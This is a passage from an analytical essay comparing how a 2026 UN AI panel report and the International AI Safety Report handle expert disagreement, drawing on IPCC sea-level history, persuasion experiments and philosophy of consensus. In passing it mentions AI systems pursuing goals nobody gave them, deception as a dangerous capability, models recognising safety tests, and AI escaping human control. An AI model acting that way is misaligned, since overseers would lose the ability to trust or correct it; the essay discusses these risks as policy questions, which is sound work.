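| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Salvaggio argues that describing AI as something that simply perceives and acts makes it easy to forget that a company chose how it would do so. Governments will use the report as a reference, Salvaggio argues, and copy this omission into their policies. Salvaggio also objects to the panel's description of data as "experience", which makes a machine sound like a person, and thinks Bengio's concern with existential risk influenced the wording. That influence is hard to check because the panel has not published who drafted the definition.

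The panel argues for a broad definition because AI is "a moving target". The term has covered hand-written symbolic rules, machine learning, systems that generate text and images, and now agents. A definition tied to one of these would soon be out of date, and the panel needs one that will last for several annual reports. Salvaggio accepts that some imprecision can make policy last longer but does not think this justifies leaving people out of the definition. That seems right, since the EU's definition is about as broad as the UN's and still includes the word "designed".

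The report's findings address human responsibility even though the definition omits it, so the charge of erasing it is too strong for the report as a whole. The panel writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm.

Leaving objectives out of the definition may also have made agreement easier. One of the main questions in the dispute over loss of control is whether an AI system can come to pursue goals that nobody gave it. Members who worry about this could have objected that the phrase "human-defined objectives" ruled it out by definition, and sceptics could have objected to a statement that AI systems have goals of their own. Both sides can accept a definition that does not mention objectives, but readers cannot tell from it that they disagree.

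A broad definition of AI can also lead people to agree on a statement while thinking of different systems. Two experts could agree that "AI" brings great benefits and serious risks, with one thinking of protein research and the other of chatbots. Salvaggio complains that the panel's examples of harm are mostly about language models, while its benefits come from other kinds of AI. The examples mostly fit this pattern. The benefits include a system that predicts protein structures and one that screens for eye disease, and the harms include chatbots that encouraged suicidal users. There are exceptions, such as language models that find old security flaws in widely used software.

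Definitions can record a dispute instead of avoiding it. The 2026 Safety Report's glossary entry for open source models notes that people disagree about which components a developer must release. In a note to a table of dangerous capabilities, including deception, Bengio and colleagues explain that they define these capabilities only by an AI system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether the system is conscious. The UN panel could have added a similar note to the phrase "perceive, learn and act".

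### Two disclaimers with the same mistake

Much of the UN panel's disclaimer is older than the panel. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report in which the UN AI Advisory Body recommended creating such a panel, has a nearly identical one, so the wording may not be a considered statement of how far the panel's 40 members agreed.

| | Advisory Body, 2024 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of agreement | "Majority consensus" | "Broad consensus" |
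| Individual points | No member is expected to endorse every one | The same |
| What members affirm | "Broad, but not unilateral, agreement" | The same |
| What they agree with | Findings and recommendations | Findings |

The panel evidently copied the text, including the word "unilateral", which makes as little sense in 2024 as in 2026. It had to drop "recommendations" because its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. It also changed "majority" to "broad".

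"Majority consensus" is an awkward phrase, because a majority can outvote people who still object, while a consensus normally requires them to stop objecting. But it does imply that more than half the members agreed, whereas "broad consensus" sets no minimum. The change could mean that the panel's members agreed more than the Advisory Body's had, or only that someone preferred the new phrase. Because the wording is inherited, it is weak evidence of how much the 40 members disagreed, and the panel could have put it in the draft before anyone objected.

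Disclaimers like these have a legitimate use. They let a scientist employed by a company or a state university sign a report without having to defend every line of it to an employer. But they apply equally to every sentence, so they don't show which ones are disputed.

The Safety Report's disclaimer has also changed. In 2024, it stated that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", although Bengio wrote in the foreword that he was proud to publish it. The 2026 edition changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent".

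## Whether partial agreement makes a report weaker

A minister who reads in a report's disclaimer that its contributors disagree has to decide how much weight to give the rest of the report. Some people would give it less because they consider divided experts a poor guide, while others would give it more because they would find it hard to believe experts who claimed to agree about everything in AI. Each view rests on several premises, some much better supported than others.

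### The case for full agreement

The argument that disagreement weakens a report has four premises:

1. Policymakers rely on experts because they cannot judge most of the evidence themselves.
2. When experts disagree, policymakers have no good way to tell who is right.
3. Policymakers then put off the decision or follow the experts who suit them, and opponents of regulation quote the dissenters.
4. When a risk is severe, delay can lead to harm that nobody can undo.

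Anyone who accepts all of this should want a panel to work hard for full agreement, even if it takes longer.

Policymakers can often act sensibly without knowing which expert is right, even though most governments clearly rely on outside experts. This matters because delay would be harmful if the worst AI risks are real. Suppose half a panel gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and the other half gives it 20%. A precaution worth taking at any probability above 0.5% makes sense on both estimates, and one worth taking only above 30% makes sense on neither. The split leaves a minister without guidance only on precautions whose threshold lies between 1% and 20%. A minister who reads only that "experts disagree" cannot work this out, because the panel has reported its disagreement poorly.

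The claim about opponents is more plausible, since critics of the IPCC have often used a single minority view against a whole report. Politicians who want action can make this easier. Mike Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* quotes Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, who in November 2009 cited the conclusion of 4,000 scientists and called it "intellectually dishonest" to present the science as an unfolding debate. If a government argues for action on the grounds that all the scientists agree, one credible dissenter can damage its case. Courts and parliaments avoid this problem because nobody expects their members to be unanimous.

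### The case for expecting disagreement

The opposite argument starts from the state of the evidence:

1. On an unsettled question, the evidence fits more than one answer.
2. Honest, well-informed experts then give different answers, because they start from different beliefs and trust different kinds of evidence.
3. A panel with members from many fields and countries will include experts on several sides.
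4. If such a panel reports full agreement anyway, the likely reasons are pressure on dissenters, a one-sided choice of members, or wording so vague that everyone can accept it.

The claim that honest experts differ is well supported. Hulme cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same evidence.

Full agreement is more suspicious on an unsettled question than on a settled one. Suppose one panel in five pressures its dissenters, and such panels report full agreement 90% of the time. Suppose also that on a 40-member panel without pressure, each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a statement about an unsettled question. All 40 will then accept it about 13% of the time, so a report of full agreement should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of pressure from 20% to about 64%. If the question is settled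 and each member's chance of accepting the statement is 99.9%, a panel without pressure agrees fully 96% of the time, and the estimate falls only to about 19%. Unanimity on whether AI systems will escape human control should therefore worry readers, unlike unanimity on whether the systems have improved since 2023.

Visible disagreement does not prove that a panel is honest. A member with a commercial interest can dissent, and a panel can publish its minor disputes while leaving out the major ones, as the 2024 interim edition of the Safety Report probably did.

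Both arguments can be mostly right, since a panel that reports its disagreements may be more accurate but less persuasive. The practical question is how much accuracy panels lose by seeking agreement and how much trust they lose by admitting disagreement.

### Sea level and the missing ice

The IPCC's 2007 assessment is the best-known example of a consensus process that may have weakened a warning. Its summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. This range included the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster, because the models could not simulate this reliably. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

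Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcome, and that the numbers given for it then become fixed in policymakers' minds. They thought governments by then needed a full account of the uncertainty, including the extreme possibilities, more than another consensus.

In the extracts that Grist published, Oppenheimer and colleagues point out that the top of the 2007 range for sea level rise was lower than in the 2001 assessment, although fast-moving ice had already significantly affected sea level over the previous 15 years. A reader who compared the two summaries could have concluded that the danger had shrunk. The researchers thought the 2007 assessment could have included extrapolations from observations, or ice experts' own estimates. They also suggested more short reports on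 special risks, perhaps by competing teams, and full assessments no more than once a decade.

Solomon, Alley and other scientists behind the 2007 assessment replied in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), that several of these statements were misleading. According to Skeptical Science, they argued that the assessment had openly stated that no consensus was possible on the size of fast ice loss, which some scientists suspected could raise sea level by 1 to 2 metres.

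Both sides seem to be right about the text. The report honestly stated that its authors could not agree on one part, but it left that part out of the range it printed. A coastal planner who used only the range would have built the sea wall too low if the ice moved quickly.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reconstructed how this happened. The 2007 authors had at least four options:

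- use the ice-sheet models and explain their limits
- estimate the fast ice loss in several simpler ways and print all the results
- present their range as a probable lower bound
- assume that ice would continue to flow at about its recent rate

They took the last option, which gave the least alarming result. Several of them said in interviews that it was the best judgement possible at the time. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

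Brysse and colleagues think this is part of a wider pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. If this is right, their errors will tend to understate the danger. For example, the IPCC's 2001 assessment projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, while the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm. Its projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

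Public attacks can reinforce the habit of caution. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of raising a false alarm, and a spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often more pessimistic than those in the IPCC's reports.

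This is suggestive, but Brysse and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. They looked at a small number of predictions, and not all of them fit the hypothesis. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed, and the IPCC's later statements on hurricanes were close to those of an independent group of experts. The study is also not fully independent of the 2007 criticism, because Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote both.

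It is also unclear how much of the caution comes from seeking consensus. Brysse and colleagues blame the norms of science, which also affect people who work alone. They suggest the tendency may be stronger in groups but say this needs more research. If they are right about the norms, a panel that published 40 separate estimates would still be somewhat too cautious.

Other checks on sea-level projections are more favorable to the IPCC. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC's 1996 assessment projected a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the actual rise was 9 cm. But the assessment underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by roughly 1 cm. The total was nearly right partly by luck. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also underestimated the ice sheets'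 contribution.

The errors are not always on the side of caution. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that projections were too high in some regions and too low in others, and that they tended to overestimate the rise caused by added water. Projections and observations agreed within the 90% confidence interval for 96% of the ocean's area.

ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises an April 2026 paper that warns that models still miss some ice processes and that planning for at least a metre of sea-level rise this century may be necessary.

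Together, these studies are decent evidence that the IPCC's consensus reports were fairly good on the most likely outcome and weaker on the extremes. A similar weakness would matter a lot for AI, where much of the dispute is about extreme outcomes. The 2026 Safety Report avoids the most obvious version of this mistake by including a dramatic acceleration among its four scenarios for 2030, even though its writers could not agree on how likely that was.

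The direction of any bias is harder to predict for AI. NASA's scientists damaged their reputation with a dramatic forecast, while the head of an AI company may attract investors with one. But superforecasters and AI experts both gave low odds to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. Each submitted their own forecast, so people can be too cautious about AI even without pressure to reach a consensus.

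### Telling people that scientists agree

The largest recent test of whether agreement persuades people is about climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) assigned 10,527 people to read one of three messages. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read the same statement and was also told that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. The third group read a control message.

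The table shows the effect of the 97% message as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. People usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (d) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
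| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. An effect of 0.02 means that the average reader supported action more than about 51% of the control group did. The message corrected people's beliefs about scientists but barely changed what they wanted governments to do.

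This counts against the idea that a report needs full agreement to influence policy, though not decisively. Participants saw only one short message, and repeated messages might do more. Some American studies have also found effects on support for action. The participants were not typical of their countries, since they came largely through social media and 68% had a degree. They also already believed, on average, that 85% of scientists agreed, so their estimates had limited room to rise.

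The 88% figure is the study's closest example of partial agreement. Adding it did not increase belief in a crisis, worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, or that it was not news, since participants had already guessed 84%. But the figure also did no measurable harm, as readers who learned that about one IPCC author in eight did not call climate change a crisis were about as worried and as willing to support action as those who did not learn this.

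In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) describe a survey experiment that varied what 1,000 Americans were told about how far scientists agreed on an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and lowered their support for dealing with it, whatever their social and economic background. Support was highest among participants who heard nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they assumed that scientists agreed.

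The two results may be compatible. A scientist who accepts that the climate is changing but would not call it a crisis is much less threatening to a policy than one who denies that there is a problem. By this reasoning, printing that contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve would probably weaken an AI report only a little, and printing that some of them think loss of control will never happen would weaken it more.

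People may also react less to dissent about AI than to dissent about the environment. Prominent computer scientists have argued about AI in public for years, so readers are less likely to assume that they agree or to be surprised by a dissent note.

### Telling people that a number is uncertain

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly if the writer expresses it in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

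In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings across the three topics.

| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
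|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Readers who saw the range understood that the number was uncertain, but they trusted it almost as much as before (d = 0.17, not statistically significant) and trusted the writers just as much. The verbal warning reduced trust in the number sharply (d = 0.75) and trust in the writers slightly (d = 0.28). A second experiment found the same effects on trust in the number, but the verbal warning did not reduce trust in the writers.

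A larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), found much the same for ranges when it tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

Individual responses vary around these averages. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older American research in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

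AI reports mostly express doubt in words. The UN panel calls the extent of some risks "poorly understood", and the Safety Report attributes views to "some experts". If readers react to these phrases as they did to the warning about unemployment, the phrases reduce trust more than numerical ranges would. That is another reason to print the range of members' estimates.

One weakness of this inference is that none of these experiments tested a range produced by disagreement among experts. The range in the unemployment text came from a single official source that knew how precise its survey was. Readers may see a range from 1% to 20% quite differently if it exists because two groups of experts disagree.

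### From the public to officials

The main readers of an AI report are officials, but these experiments tested general audiences. An official has more time to read, can ask an adviser what a phrase means, and may know some of the authors. This should make officials less likely to reject a whole report because of one dissent note. But officials also have budgets to protect and ministers to please, so they have stronger reasons than survey participants to use a dissent note as an excuse to reject the report.

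No lobbyists took part in the experiments. People who worry about delay mainly fear that organised opponents will repeat a dissenting view for years, and a survey completed in one sitting cannot measure this. Lobbyists can exploit false confidence too, as NASA's critics did in 1992.

The largest difference between AI and climate change is that climate scientists agree on their field's central question. Većkalov and colleagues told people that 97% of climate scientists agree, a true figure that many had underestimated. Experts have no similar agreement on most of the disputed questions about AI. A panel that claimed they did would gain some trust at first, but could lose much more when a member contradicted it in public.

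A better test would show officials the same finding in different forms. One group could read that the panel agrees, another could read that 38 of 40 members agree, along with the two dissenters' reasons, and a third could read that "some experts" disagree. The officials could then say what they would advise their minister to do.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have asked when people *should* trust a consensus, which these experiments don't address. Forty experts may agree because they are right, but they may also agree because they trained together, share an employer or feel pressure to finish the meeting.

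Boaz Miller (2013) proposed three conditions under which agreement is a mark of knowledge, which Hulme summarises:

- Social calibration: the experts use the same standards of evidence and the same basic categories.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: different lines of evidence seem to lead to the same conclusion.
- Social diversity: the experts come from different social backgrounds.

Calibration is a problem for both AI reports. An economist may want to see an effect in national statistics before believing in it, while a computer scientist may be satisfied with a benchmark. Words such as "likely" have no fixed scale, which makes this worse.

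The evidence converges more for some findings than for others. Test scores, mathematics competitions and the length of software tasks that AI can complete all show rapid improvement, so agreement that AI is improving is good evidence that it is. Agreement that the risk of losing control of AI is growing has a weaker basis, because it depends largely on laboratory tests, which models may recognise as tests, and on theoretical arguments that some experts find unconvincing.

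Diversity matters in Miller's test because it makes a shared background less likely to explain the agreement. The UN panel is very diverse by nationality and sex, but in AI the most relevant background may be a person's funding, employer or expectations about the technology, and the UN did not have to balance its members on any of these. The Safety Report may do better on expectations, since its contributors include well-known people who expect an explosive acceleration and others who expect slow change.

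John Beatty and Alfred Moore (2010) care more about how a group reaches its position than about how many members believe it. They describe "deliberative acceptance", in which members agree to let a statement stand as the group's view, and those who still think it wrong accept that the others took their objections seriously. They argue that such a minority makes the statement more credible, because dissenters have a motive to complain about the process, and if they don't, that is some evidence that it was fair.

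The UN panel's sign-off is close to this model, because members could accept the text as the panel's position without believing every sentence. But nobody recorded an objection, so outsiders cannot ask a dissenter whether the discussion was fair. The Safety Report is further from the model, because its advisers comment on the text but do not vote on whether to accept it.

Deliberative acceptance also depends on good faith. A member who works for an AI company could refuse to call any discussion fair, and a junior member might call every discussion fair to avoid trouble. Deliberative acceptance would work better if the panel also published its members' interests.

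The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that scientists should aim for consensus at all. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), she argues that dissent is healthy as long as each rival theory has some empirical successes that the others lack. She thinks agreement is right only when one theory has all the successes.

By Solomon's standard, economists should still disagree about AI and jobs, because the American and Danish data support different views. Disagreement about whether AI progress would stall after 2025 is harder to justify, because scores on the FrontierMath test kept rising sharply in 2026. The UN panel's passage on economic growth, which includes rival forecasts, comes closest to meeting the standard, and its passage on loss of control is furthest from it.

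These tests suit single statements better than whole reports. A reader could reasonably trust the UN panel on how capable AI has become but withhold judgement on how likely it is to escape control, even though the same 40 people approved both statements.

### The UN University's case for consensus

Two months before the General Assembly appointed the panel, four researchers made the case for such bodies in a United Nations University policy brief, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025). The brief starts from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how a science develops. At first, many theories compete and there are no agreed ground rules. Scientists then settle on a shared framework and work within it until they find too many results that do not fit. They lose confidence in the framework, and eventually a new one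 replaces it.

Velasco and colleagues conclude from this that a new technology can become established only when scientists agree on what it is and how people can use it. They think scientists don't yet agree on this for AI, so governments may have to scrap and rewrite their policies.

The conclusion about unstable policy is plausible, but the argument from Kuhn seems weak. In some countries more than half the population already uses AI, so the technology has become established without a consensus. And in Kuhn's account, scientists adopt a framework because it solves problems that others cannot. A panel can report that scientists have adopted a framework, but negotiating a text won't speed up the adoption. Velasco and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe consensus as the endpoint of a rigorous evaluation of evidence.

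Genetically modified food shows how partial agreement can be useful. Scientists from several fields concluded that approved modified crops were no riskier to health than conventional ones, and public debate then often moved on to ethics, economics and regulation. An AI panel could be similarly useful if it settled some factual disputes, but the evidence on crops took decades to accumulate, and the UN panel reports every year.

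The brief's practical advice is stronger. Velasco and colleagues recommend separating assessment from regulation, citing the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which since 1955 has assessed the effects of radiation and left safety standards to other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also want panels to draw on social science, local knowledge and private companies, and to find new ways to handle the growing volume of research. A panel could follow all of this advice without its members agreeing on every finding.

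The lead author heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the AI panel's secretariat, and the other three work at the university whose staff later helped the panel with drafting. They know the system well but have an interest in its success. To their credit, they include a case that does not help their argument.

### What governments do with agreement

More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008. They criticised industrial farming and favoured methods that rely more on local ecosystems. Several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected the final assessment. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to different economic interests and entrenched policies, which more agreement among the experts would not have changed.

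Governments can also fail to agree after hundreds of scientists have finished their work. In December 2025, the UN Environment Programme published its largest-ever assessment of the environment without the usual negotiated summary, because countries disagreed about fossil fuels. According to AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025), this had never happened before. As with the IPCC's country groups in 2014, the longer report remained available, but policymakers lost the part they were most likely to read.

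A divided report can still have a large influence. The IPCC's 1990 assessment openly acknowledged dissent, yet Oppenheimer and colleagues credit it with helping to bring about the negotiations for the UN's climate convention. The dissenters did not stop governments from acting, perhaps because the main finding was clear and governments already wanted to negotiate.

The record for AI is much shorter, and governments rarely explain why they use or ignore a report. The Safety Report's 2024 interim edition states that its contributors disagreed on several major questions. In the same month, 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. The contributors' disagreements did not prevent that agreement, though the report may have had little to do with it.

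The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, whose writers described a "high degree of convergence" on the core findings. This also fits badly with the idea that agreement wins support. However, a new administration had taken office in between, which probably mattered far more than the experts' agreement.

It is too early to say how governments will use the UN panel's report, published in July 2026, but their requests to the panel give some idea of what they care about. Britain and the European Union asked about the handling of disagreement, while China, Iran and India asked for more attention to capacity-building, developing countries and opportunities. A more united report on the same topics would not have met those three countries' requests.
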